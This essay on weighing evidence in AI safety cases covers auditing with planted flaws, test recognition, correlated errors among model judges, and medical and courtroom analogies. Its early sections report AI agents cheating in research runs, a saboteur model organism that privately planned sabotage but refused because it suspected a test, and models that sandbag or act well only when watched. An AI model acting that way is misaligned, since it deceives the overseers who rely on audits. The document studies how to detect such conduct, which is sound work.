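Some searches that find nothing come with a much smaller check. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), three auditors, each built on a different company's model, looked for cheating in the same 40 runs by AI agents and flagged none. The researchers also tested the auditors on five runs known to contain cheating. Even a perfect score on five cases is compatible with a true detection rate of 48%. Someone had already noticed the cheating in those five runs, so it was probably easier to spot than any that remained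 undetected.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

Planted flaws give a good estimate of d only if they are about as hard to find as natural ones. There are several reasons to think they are easier. For example, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training a model on a narrow topic leaves traces in its internal activity, which researchers can read by comparing that activity with the original model's.

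In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to believe false facts about baking, prefer Italian food or bring up submarines. They used seven training methods and tried to make each behavior equally strong across versions. Tools that read a model's internal activity still found the behavior much more easily in some versions than in others. It was often harder to find when they blended it into the model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise.

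Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* describes another giveaway. Some AuditBench models learned their behaviour from invented documents about a fictional AI system. In the smaller versions, built on the model Qwen, 15% of 18,584 responses mentioned that system or its fictional maker, often when the prompt was unrelated to AI. One commenter reported that an auditor with a tool for surfacing such leaks found 73% of AuditBench's planted behaviours, but warned that a model with a real hidden flaw wouldn't leak this way. In a reply to the post, an AuditBench author said that the benchmark's main results come from the Llama versions.

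Clumsy training can also make a flaw harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retested published model organisms and found that many had lost some of their ability to chat or reason normally. Among 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, one tool for reading internal activity worked better on those that had kept more general ability. Other models had learned to answer only yes or no, so an auditor who asked for an explanation didn't get one.

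So a developer can't allow for the difference by reducing the auditor's success rate by a fixed amount. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditors on models trained in many ways. Averaged across tools, their agent succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22% on the hardest. A cautious developer could use the lower figure, though natural flaws may be even harder to find.

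### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well in every audit and badly elsewhere. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites earlier work in which some models said they suspected a test in 17% to 21% of audits. It also cites other work in which models rated Petri audits less realistic than matching transcripts from real use 95% of the time.

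How much test recognition weakens the evidence depends on whether a flawed model recognises some audits or all of them. Suppose a search has a 50% chance of finding the flaw, but the model recognises one audit in five and behaves well in it. The chance drops to 40%, and ten searches that find nothing still have a likelihood ratio of about 165. But if every audit contains something that reveals it as a test, such as files that a language model has obviously made up, no number of audits will expose the flaw. q should include the chance of this. The 17% to 21% figures don't show which case applies, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

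One of the saboteur models that Treutlein and colleagues trained shows how a model could pass. In a simulated conversation, an employee with a fake authorization code pressed it to deploy another AI system outside the company. In its private reasoning, the model wrote that its goal was to sabotage Anthropic, but that if this was a test, refusing might build trust and give it more freedom later. It then refused. Anyone who saw only its actions would have found nothing wrong in the transcript.

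Some developers leave out audits that the model seems to have recognised as tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 320 audits per model, from which the developers drop any that malfunctioned or that the judge rates as evaluation-aware. Leaving out a clean result makes sense if the model suspected a test, because the result is weak evidence. But this doesn't remove audits in which the model suspected a test without saying so, so it does little to reduce q. A person should also read any dropped transcript in which the model misbehaved, because it may contain a real failure.

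Making audits more realistic should help more. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts each audit from a real coding session, so the auditor doesn't have to invent the whole environment. When Anthropic tried suppressing Mythos Preview's internal signals of being tested, certain kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common. But Anthropic has no direct evidence that this method would reliably expose a flaw that a model shows only when it thinks a situation is real. Anthropic relies mainly on its staff's real use of the model, which avoids the problem of the model suspecting a test but covers fewer extreme situations. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some suspicion may be unavoidable, because many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't do yet, and a model that knows this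 could reasonably suspect a test when given such a task.

Training against an auditor can also make a clean audit less informative. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure. The main experiments reserved Petri as a final test, but in another experiment the agents spent a week directly improving two models' Petri results. Suppose such a model started with a 10% chance of having a flaw, and q, the chance that Petri misses a flaw, is 0.2. If the training removes every flaw that Petri can find, the chance falls to 2%. If it only teaches the model to behave well in conversations like Petri's, the chance stays at 10%. The final audit looks equally clean in both cases. Anthropic says it doesn't train directly against its own audits, although it does act on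 what they find.

### Counting failures but not empty searches

One option is an asymmetric rule, under which results from an unvalidated tool may count against a safety claim but never for it. The main argument for it is that people can confirm a failure however bad the tool that found it, whereas the value of an empty search depends on d and q. Empty searches are also easy to produce. The ordinary version of Gray Swan's Shade succeeded far less often than the stronger one on the same scenarios, and a weak enough tool might have found nothing. Giving developers credit for empty searches would give them a reason to use weak tools.

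The asymmetric rule works better if only confirmed failures count and an unconfirmed flag is just a reason to investigate, because false flags are likely across many audits. If each audit of a flawless model has a 1% chance of a false flag, 320 audits will produce at least one 96% of the time, so a single unconfirmed flag is hardly evidence of anything. Checking a flag takes time and may not settle the matter. One of the harmless models in the sabotage test gave a clearly false report when acting as a monitor, which a real audit would have had to follow up. One of the three planted behaviours that Anthropic's agent missed in 2025 was a kind of deliberate underperformance on research that people could mistake for ordinary weakness.

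Even then, a developer that runs 10,000 searches can only do worse under the rule than one that runs ten. The rule discourages thorough testing unless it also sets a minimum amount of searching.

A more serious objection is that the rule makes some safety claims impossible to support. A claim that a model has no hidden goal rests largely on searches that found nothing. To validate such a search, a developer would need models with hidden goals that arose naturally, and planted goals are a disputed substitute. Under a strict version of the rule, the developer could search for years and still get no credit. Defenders can reply that the developer should make a weaker claim, for example that its search found 80% of a published set of planted flaws and found no flaws in the new model. That claim is easy to support, but whoever decides about release still needs to know how likely the model is to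 have a flaw.

The asymmetric rule is wrong as a rule about what to believe. If finding a flaw would make safety less probable, finding none must make it more probable, because the probability before the search is a weighted average of the probabilities after each possible result. With a 10% chance of a flaw and a q of 0.2, a very thorough search finds a flaw 8% of the time. The other 92% of the time, it finds nothing, and the probability of a flaw falls to 2.2%. Someone who kept that probability at 10% after an empty search would overestimate the risk on average.

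The rule is easier to defend as a restriction on what developers may put in a safety case, because the evidence it discards never has a likelihood ratio above 1/q. That limit is 2 for a subtle flaw with a q of 0.5, but 20 for a blatant one with a q of 0.05, so the rule could discard strong evidence against blatant flaws. A developer that wants credit for an empty search could state and justify its q for each kind of flaw, so that readers who think a value is too low can substitute their own.

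## Correlated errors when models grade models

Two model judges can agree because they make the same mistake, even when they come from different companies. In that case, a developer that adds the second judge to check the first gains no evidence from their agreement. Several red-teaming models that all find nothing may likewise have missed the same problem, so their agreement can look more convincing than it is. How much a second model adds depends on how often both are wrong on the same case, which can't be determined from their separate error rates.

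### Two judges that miss the same failure

Consider only the unsafe transcripts, and let p1 and p2 be the shares of them that two judges miss. If the judges' mistakes are unrelated, both miss a share of p1 × p2. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

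The correlation ρ is 0 if the two models' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated mistakes.

The error rates also limit how often both models can be wrong. This can't exceed the better model's error rate, and it must be at least p1 + p2 − 1 if that is above zero. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models are wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, but they could both be wrong as much as 5% of the time. In that case the weaker model repeats every mistake the better one makes, so comparing their answers exposes none of those mistakes. A second checker can therefore be useless even when the correlation is well below 1. Here it is only 0.69, because the weaker model also makes mistakes that the better one doesn't.

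A modest correlation can decide whether the 2% claim holds. Suppose each of two judges catches half of all failures, and at least one of them flags 1.4% of the transcripts. As with a single judge, the failure rate can't exceed the flagged share divided by the share of failures that the pair catches:

| Correlation between misses | Failures that both judges miss | Highest possible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
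| 0 | 25% | 1.9% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 2.0% |
| 0.4 | 35% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 50% | 2.8% |

Assuming that judges' errors are independent is most misleading when the judges are accurate. If two judges each miss 2% of failures and the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.4, both miss the same 0.82% of failures, about 20 times the 0.04% expected under independence. If each judge misses half of all failures, the same correlation raises the share that both miss by a factor of only 1.4.

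Judges can make correlated errors just because they find the same cases hard. In the earlier example, where three judges caught most of the 100 obvious failures and almost none of the 300 subtle ones, the correlation between any two judges' misses is about 0.87. The panel misses the subtle failures whether the cause is shared training or plain difficulty.

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured how often three small open models accept the same false statements, which is close to a panel of judges missing the same failure. Zhou and Lin altered a number or a name in true statements and asked each model whether the results were true. The correlation between the models' misses averaged about 0.40 for altered numbers and 0.37 for altered names. Among the altered statements that GPT-4o recognised as false, all three models accepted 16% of those with a wrong number and 3% of those with a wrong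 name, which are respectively 3 and 18 times the rates that independent errors would produce. A rule that sends only disagreements to a person would have let all of these through.

When the judges also had a trusted source to check each statement against, they never unanimously accepted a false one from these sets. For a judge of AI agents, the equivalent might be a log of the files an agent changed, used in place of the agent's own account. Larger models didn't solve the problem. On 190 false scientific claims without sources, three large models unanimously accepted 21, while the three small ones unanimously accepted 10. The correlation was only about 0.08 for statements that contradicted themselves, so a correlation that a developer measures on one kind of failure may not hold for another.

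### Nine judges worth about two

For a larger panel, the effective sample size is the number of independent judges that would be as informative as the whole group:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of each pair. The formula comes from survey statistics, where it describes how much random error remains after averaging correlated answers. Nine judges count as nine independent judges if their errors are uncorrelated, and as one if their errors are identical. The result cannot exceed 1/φ, so at a correlation of 0.4 a thousand judges count as fewer than 2.5 independent ones.

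*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured correlated errors in nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, Kohli treated the majority answer from 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

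The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than its best member at 71.8%. Kohli also simulated nine judges that had the same individual error rates, including higher rates on harder items, but made their errors independently. Their majority was right about 94% of the time. Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looks. The real judges were unanimous on 319 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of them. With independent errors, a unanimous answer would have been wrong only about once in 5,000 cases.

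More sophisticated ways of combining the judges' votes hardly helped. Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates judges' error rates from their agreement with each other, and a vote weighted by each judge's accuracy. Across four datasets, neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and a panel with independent errors. Weighting the judges by how their errors correlate closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another. Having the judges reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more correlated.

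These were language tasks, not safety verdicts, and sentence pairs often have more than one defensible reading. Some of the shared "errors" may be cases where the models reasonably sided with a minority of the annotators. That can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 judges on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. On RewardBench, a set of paired answers with fixed correct choices, it was worth 2.0. By comparison, Kohli estimates that ten people drawn from the annotators would be worth between 4 and 6. A panel of safety judges could be worth more or less than 2.18, so a developer would have to measure it.

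### Whether errors converge as models improve

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may not fade as models improve.

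Two models can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict because some wrong options are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement with a baseline from the other models on the same question. But for a developer that relies on agreement, a shared error is just as dangerous whether it comes from a plausible wrong option or from shared training data.

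In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are, adjusting for accuracy because accurate models often agree simply by being right. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend. The study covered only multiple-choice questions and didn't establish a cause.

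Two papers from 2026 also found that models make correlated errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some correlation between forecasting errors is expected, because everyone who gives an event a 30% chance is wrong in the same direction when it happens, but this applies to people as well, so it doesn't explain the difference.

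Judges that are built differently may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two classifiers that only return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. It examined the errors that each classifier made most confidently when grading essays, dialogues and other texts. Three current language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, repeated 96% of the first classifier's confident errors and 86.5% of the second's, compared with about half if the errors had been independent. But human raters disagreed on most of the first classifier's confident errors, so some may be defensible readings. The second classifier is a retrained language model, which makes its overlap with the three language models less surprising.

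Rising correlation between judges' errors doesn't by itself make a panel worse. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, assumes that progress removes the errors peculiar to one model faster than the errors all models share. Suppose two judges both miss 1% of failures for a shared reason, and each misses 9% of the rest for reasons of its own. Each then misses about 10% of all failures, 1.8% get past both, and the correlation between their misses is 0.09. If better judges cut the 9% to 1%, each misses 2%, 1.0% get past both, and the correlation rises to 0.50. The better pair lets fewer failures through, but the second judge now catches only about half of what the first misses, down from about four fifths.

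### Shared errors that show without labels

Measuring the correlation between models' errors requires labels, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without them. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one is true, and ask each model about the two claims separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. The fraction of pairs on which this happens is the "consistency floor", a guaranteed minimum for the rate of joint error.

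The floor can be well below the real rate of joint error. In Gorbett and colleagues' example, two models judge 100 pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Both models accept the false claim in ten pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. The floor is therefore 6%, while the real rate is 10%. The floor misses the other four pairs because both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which looks exactly like agreement on the truth.

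Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models of very different sizes. On three of their datasets, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, but the floor, meaning the share that could be proved false from unlabelled answers, was only 2% to 11%. A developer could use the same check on safety judges by asking separately whether an agent stayed within its permissions and whether it exceeded them. A high floor would be a good reason to distrust the panel, but a floor of zero would be little reassurance, because judges can be consistently wrong. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, unlabelled answers can never rule out that everything the two models jointly accept is false.

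Choosing judges from different companies does little to reduce the errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models got wrong fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but the share of joint errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for only about half of the joint errors, and the rest come from how often each model is wrong. The joint error rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer has far more to gain from finding a good pair than from choosing models from different companies.

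Results from Kohli's panel suggest the same thing. In each of the three pairs with the most correlated errors, the two judges came from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the effective number of judges from 2.18 to 1.93.

Using probes to read models' internal activity doesn't make errors independent either. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers. Joint errors fell from about 13% with written answers to 9% with probes only because the probes were more accurate.

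### Judges and their own families

When a developer has one of its models grade another, the judge may miss the mistakes that the tested model tends to make. Kim and colleagues show this effect when a judge's own answers serve as the answer key. The judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one, so it overstates the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company.

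Goel and colleagues found a similar effect when judges graded free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a much larger Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). Across nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's got higher scores, even after allowing for accuracy.

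A judge may also favor its own family's writing. This is hard to measure, because the family's answers may really be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four families of open models from 2024. It shows that comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others mostly measures quality, so the researchers kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. For example, they tested whether Qwen's answers did better with a Qwen judge than with the other three. All four families did better with a judge from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Much of this effect seems to come from familiarity, since it shrank by 61% when the researchers controlled for how predictable each judge found the text.

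Results for newer models are more mixed. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200. The models then rated the choices without being told which model had made them. Overall self-preference disappeared after Chae and colleagues controlled for quality and excluded two judges that each gave at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. But labelling a set of choices "your own selection" rather than "another language model" raised its score by about 0.4 points on a 7-point scale, whether or not the label was true.

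These results may not conflict. Chae and colleagues used a task with no model-written text, which removes the familiar wording that seemed to drive much of the preference in the older models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that even the direction of the bias varies between models. Of 20 models, eight favoured their own outputs, nine marked them down and three showed no clear bias. For safety verdicts, *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, found no strong evidence that leading models judged models from their own family more leniently.

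A developer therefore can't correct for a judge's preference for its own model family by subtracting a fixed amount from the scores. The developer can easily hide the tested model's name from the judge, but measuring the remaining bias requires human labels for each combination of judge and tested model. Kim and colleagues recommend such labels for measuring error rates in general.

### Sound pieces and an overconfident whole

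The same problem arises when a developer combines whole studies instead of votes. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether the next AI system is safe. They argue that this could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. Some studies may contain errors that reviewers miss. The assessment can also fail when every study is sound, if whoever combines them misjudges how far their uncertainties overlap.

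In their example, ten research papers each give evidence that the next system isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. All ten may assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, they all lose their force as evidence. Each paper could still be correct in what it reports and accurate about its own uncertainty. A reader who treats the papers as independent will overlook the shared assumption and conclude that scheming is very unlikely.

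Bowkis and colleagues trace this overlap to three sources. The agents share weights and training data, the human reviewers share biases, and the research shares methods and assumptions. They also point out that checking studies two at a time may not reveal the overlap. Suppose two tests each err independently half the time, and a third errs exactly when only one of the first two does. Any two of the tests are then independent, so the effective sample size is 3, yet the first two tests' errors determine the third's. The overlap can also change suddenly. If a new system learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed no such manipulation fails at once.

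The obvious remedies don't remove the difficulty. If an agent picks out a few key papers, the conclusion depends on its judgment about which papers matter. People could break the assessment into small questions that are easier to check, but somebody still has to recombine the answers. Existing schemes, such as a debate between two AI systems, treat that step as straightforward.

This is an argument rather than an experiment, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has the same weakness. Kohli's comparison of models with people gives some support to their claim that AI research will overlap more than human research, but it covers only a language task.

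Treating correlated tests as independent can greatly overstate the evidence for a safety claim. Suppose ten tests each support the claim with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the tests are independent, the combined ratio is about 59,000. If they are as correlated as Kohli's judges, they provide about as much evidence as 2.2 independent tests, and the combined ratio is 3 to the power of 2.2, or roughly 11.

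| Treatment of the ten tests | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 59,000 | 99.998% |
| Worth 2.2 tests | Roughly 11 | 92% |
| Counted once | 3 | 75% |

The figure of 11 is only a rough guide. The calculation is exact if each test gives a measurement with normally distributed errors and every pair of tests is equally correlated, but pass-or-fail tests can behave quite differently. Suppose a safe model always passes, and an unsafe one passes each test a third of the time, which includes a 10% chance that a shared flaw lets it pass every test. For unsafe models, the correlation between two tests is then 0.22, so the calculation treats ten tests as 3.3 independent ones and gives a ratio of about 39. The true ratio for ten passes is about 10, and more tests can't raise it above 10 because an unsafe model has at least a 10% chance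 of passing them all. The shared flaw limits the evidence in the same way as q, the chance that a red-teamer is completely unable to find a flaw.

### Discounting the group

Discounting each test separately doesn't solve this. If a developer takes the square root of each test's ratio of 3, ten tests still multiply to 243, and twenty multiply to about 59,000, the same as ten tests without the discount. A discount for correlation has to apply to the tests as a group, so that each extra test adds less than the one before. At the correlation Kohli measured, the combined ratio of tests that each have a ratio of 3 would never exceed about 17, however many were run.

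Tests belong in the same group if one fault could invalidate all of them. Ten Petri scenarios that use the same auditor and the same judge form a group, even if the scenarios are very different. Staff reports from real use of the model would not belong to this group, because they depend on neither the auditor nor the judge. Safety cases often combine different kinds of argument for this reason.

When nobody knows how correlated the tests are, the developer should count the group once, so that ten tests with a likelihood ratio of 3 contribute a single 3. This is right if the tests always pass or fail together, and usually too harsh if they are partly independent, but the true combined ratio can also be lower than 3. Suppose a safe model passes each test 90% of the time, independently, while an unsafe one has a 30% chance of passing all ten and otherwise passes none. The safe model then passes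 all ten 35% of the time and the unsafe one 30%, a ratio of only 1.2. If the tests have different ratios, the developer should choose in advance which one to count, because picking the strongest result afterwards would overstate the evidence.

Counting the group once gives a developer no credit for running more tests. To earn that credit, it can run the whole panel on known failures. It can treat the panel as a single judge that flags a transcript whenever any member does, so it doesn't need to work out every correlation. Modelling the panel in more detail often isn't worth the extra labels required. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared simple ways of combining seven judges with a table, built from human labels, of what each pattern of verdicts means. Seven yes-or-no judges can produce 128 patterns, and many of them may rarely or never appear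 in a small labelled set. The simple methods had smaller errors in 16 of 20 comparisons, though the difference was statistically clear in only 11.

Suppose three judges each miss 10 of 50 known failures. If their errors were independent, all three would miss a given failure less than 1% of the time. If the developer finds that all three miss the same seven, the panel's measured sensitivity is 86%, with a 95% interval from about 73% to 94%. That figure already includes the effect of the judges' shared blind spots, at least for failures like those 50.

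## Weak evidence in medical reviews and in court

A developer that hasn't tested its automated judges on known failures has to rely on judgment to decide how much to discount their results. Medical reviewers have tried for decades to discount flawed studies this way, and many now advise against it. Courts more often ask whether a jury should hear weak evidence at all.

A systematic review collects the studies on one question, such as whether a drug prevents deaths, and often combines their results in a weighted average called a meta-analysis. Cochrane, an international network that publishes such reviews, explains in an archived version of its Handbook that more precise studies get more weight. Precision concerns only random error, so a small study can be imprecise and still be right on average. Adding patients to a biased study, meaning one that is wrong on average, makes its result more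 precise without correcting the bias.

### One sound study and one biased one

Suppose a drug does nothing, so its true effect is 0. A sound study reports an effect of 0. In a second study the doctors knew which patients were getting the drug, and it reports 2. Each result has a standard error of 0.5. A reviewer who suspects the second study could treat it in several ways:

| Treatment of the biased study | Combined estimate | 95% interval |
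|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 1.00 | 0.3 to 1.7 |
| Half weight | 0.67 | −0.1 to 1.4 |
| Bias model | 0.17 | −0.7 to 1.1 |
| Exclusion | 0.00 | −1.0 to 1.0 |

Halving the weight removes only a third of the error, because the biased study still pulls the average towards 2. Excluding the study removes all of the error but leaves a wider interval. For the bias model, the reviewer guesses that the flaw added about 1 to the result, give or take 1. She subtracts 1 from the reported 2 and increases the study's variance from 0.25 to 1.25 to allow for her uncertainty, so the study gets a fifth of the sound study's weight. The real bias was 2, so her guess was too low, but the estimate is still close to the truth. If she had guessed that the flaw lowered the result by 1, the estimate would have been 0.5.

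Down-weighting gets worse as biased studies accumulate. With ten biased studies and one sound one, giving each biased study half weight produces an estimate of 1.67, when the true value is 0. The bias model also fails if the reviewer treats the ten biases as unrelated. The estimate is then 0.67, and its interval of 0.1 to 1.2 excludes the true value. If she assumes that all ten studies share one bias of unknown size, the estimate is 0.2 and the interval includes 0.

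The same thing happens with a judge that misses most failures. Suppose people label 1,000 random transcripts and find 25 unsafe ones, a rate of 2.5%, while the judge flags 1% of 10,000 others. A cautious developer uses a power prior to give the judge a tenth of its normal weight, so its result counts as 10 flags in 1,000. The combined rate is 35 in 2,000, or 1.75%, which is under the 2% limit even though the rate from the human labels alone is above it. The developer would do better to use the labels to correct for the judge's misses, or to leave the judge out.

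### Scoring the quality of studies

Reviewers used to choose weights by rating each study on a checklist and adding up the points. The training slides in Cochrane's *Risk of bias assessments* introduce this as an obvious solution, along with excluding trials that score below a threshold. They then quote the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, who in 1994 called quality scoring an "insidious form of subjectivity masquerading as objectivity".

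Peter Jüni and colleagues showed in 1999 that a review's conclusion can depend on which quality scale the reviewer chooses. They applied 25 published scales to the same 17 trials, which compared two kinds of heparin for preventing blood clots after surgery. The newer kind looked better only in the low-quality trials according to six of the scales, and only in the high-quality trials according to seven others.

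Greenland and Keith O'Rourke made the mathematical case against quality weights in 2001. They argued that quality has many dimensions, and which ones matter depends on the subject. Poor randomisation may exaggerate an effect while patients dropping out may hide it, but a single score combines the two flaws as if they were interchangeable. Even with a perfect score, a biased study given any weight above zero still biases the average. They accepted that quality weighting could be worthwhile if it reduced random error by more than the bias it added, but they preferred to model how results change with each feature of a study, such as whether the doctors knew who got the drug.

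The epidemiologist Suhail Doi has defended quality weighting on that condition. A method he published with Lukman Thalib in 2008 shifts weight from low-quality studies to the others. In 2015, Doi and colleagues reported that an updated version had a lower mean squared error in simulations than the standard random-effects method, and did no worse than that method when the quality scores were assigned at random. They also reanalysed trials of magnesium for heart attacks, where small trials had found a large benefit and a trial of about 58,000 patients had found none. The standard method put the odds of death 29% lower with magnesium. Quality weighting put them 19% lower, with a confidence interval that included no effect. This was closer to the large trial's result but left most of the apparent benefit in place.

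Doi is right that a biased study can be worth including. In the example with two studies, half weight has a smaller typical error than exclusion whenever the bias is less than 1, which is twice the standard error. An automated judge can also be worth including when human labels are scarce. If 100 labels measure the failure rate to within about 1 percentage point and the judge's flag rate is off by half a point, giving the judge a third of the weight cuts the typical error by nearly a third. This advantage shrinks as people label more transcripts, and a developer can't tell whether it exists without some idea of the size of the bias. Checking the failure rate against a 2% limit also requires an interval that contains the true rate, which a smaller typical error doesn't guarantee.

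### Estimating the bias

Rebecca Turner and colleagues described a practical form of bias modelling in 2009. They reanalysed eight studies of anti-D, an injection given to pregnant women to prevent a dangerous immune reaction to the baby's blood. Only one was a randomised trial. Assessors described an ideal study, compared each real study with it, and gave a range for how much each flaw might have changed the result. They separated internal bias, which comes from how researchers ran a study, from external bias, which arises when the patients, doses or outcomes differ from those that matter for the decision. The adjustment made the estimated benefit about 10% larger and almost tripled its variance, which makes the interval around the estimate about 1.7 times as wide. A simple discount would also have widened the interval, but it would not have shown that the flaws, on balance, had probably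 hidden some of the benefit.

Medical reviewers can check their opinions about bias against data. In 2012 Jelena Savović and colleagues compared trials within 234 meta-analyses and found that those without clear blinding exaggerated treatment effects by about 13% on average. In 2020 Helene Moustgaard and colleagues found no such average difference in another 142 meta-analyses. So even a correction based on hundreds of comparisons may not hold for the next set of trials. AI developers have far less data on how much each kind of flaw distorts an automated judge's results.

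Cochrane is wary of both weighting studies by their risk of bias and modelling the bias. The archived version of the Cochrane Handbook "emphatically discouraged" scales that add up to a single score. Version 6 accepts that studies at high risk of bias should have less influence, but finds none of the weighting methods good enough to recommend. It doesn't encourage bias models in Cochrane reviews either, because they need strong assumptions and expertise that few reviewers have, though it says they might serve as a secondary check. It advises reviewers to base the main analysis on studies at low risk of bias, or to present separate results for each level of risk. It discourages pooling all the studies and discussing their flaws only in the text, because readers may remember the pooled result and forget the discussion.

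A developer can follow this advice with little extra work by reporting its estimate with and without the unvalidated judge. If the estimate is below 2% only when the judge is included, readers can see that the claim depends on the judge.

### Admissibility and weight

In a US jury trial, the court first decides whether evidence is admissible, meaning whether the jury may hear it. The jury then decides the evidence's weight, meaning how much it should count. So the court can discard evidence by ruling it inadmissible, and the jury can discount evidence that the court admits.

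The Supreme Court set out the modern test for admitting scientific expert testimony in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether an anti-nausea drug had caused birth defects. It told trial courts to consider whether scientists can test the expert's method and have done so, whether it has passed peer review, its "known or potential" error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether other experts accept it. The Court set no maximum error rate and made no factor decisive. The word "potential" also leaves room for methods whose error rates nobody has measured. The Court relied on cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions to deal with evidence that is shaky but admissible.

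Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side offering an expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A 2023 amendment added the "more likely than not" standard to the rule's text. According to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), one reason was that many courts had treated the requirements as questions about the weight of the testimony and left them to the jury.

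A threshold like this can admit one report and exclude another that is almost equally informative. In the earlier model, an instrument is either reliable or gives positive reports at random half the time. If the chance that it is reliable is 49%, a positive report has a likelihood ratio of 2.9. At 51%, the ratio is 3.1. A court applying the standard to that chance would exclude the first report and admit the second. The threshold does give parties a reason to validate a method before trial, because they can lose the evidence completely if they don't.

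### Forensic matching without error rates

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology examined methods that match marks found at a crime scene to a person or object. A firearms examiner, for instance, compares scratches on two bullets and decides whether they came from the same gun. The council concluded that such a method has no established validity until researchers have measured how often it gives wrong answers. For methods that depend on an examiner's judgment, it wanted "black-box" studies, in which many examiners judge samples whose true source only the researchers know, and it did not accept experience, certification or professional consensus as substitutes. The council wrote that without good estimates of accuracy, a statement that two samples match has "no probative value", which means its likelihood ratio should be treated as 1.

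The advisers found that fingerprint comparison met their standard, although its error rate was higher than many jurors would expect. The rate of false matches could have been as high as 1 in 306 in one study and 1 in 18 in another. Bite-mark comparison fell far short of the standard. For firearms, the advisers found only one suitably designed study and wanted at least one more. Examiners in that study compared about 2,180 pairs of samples from different guns and wrongly declared 22 matches.

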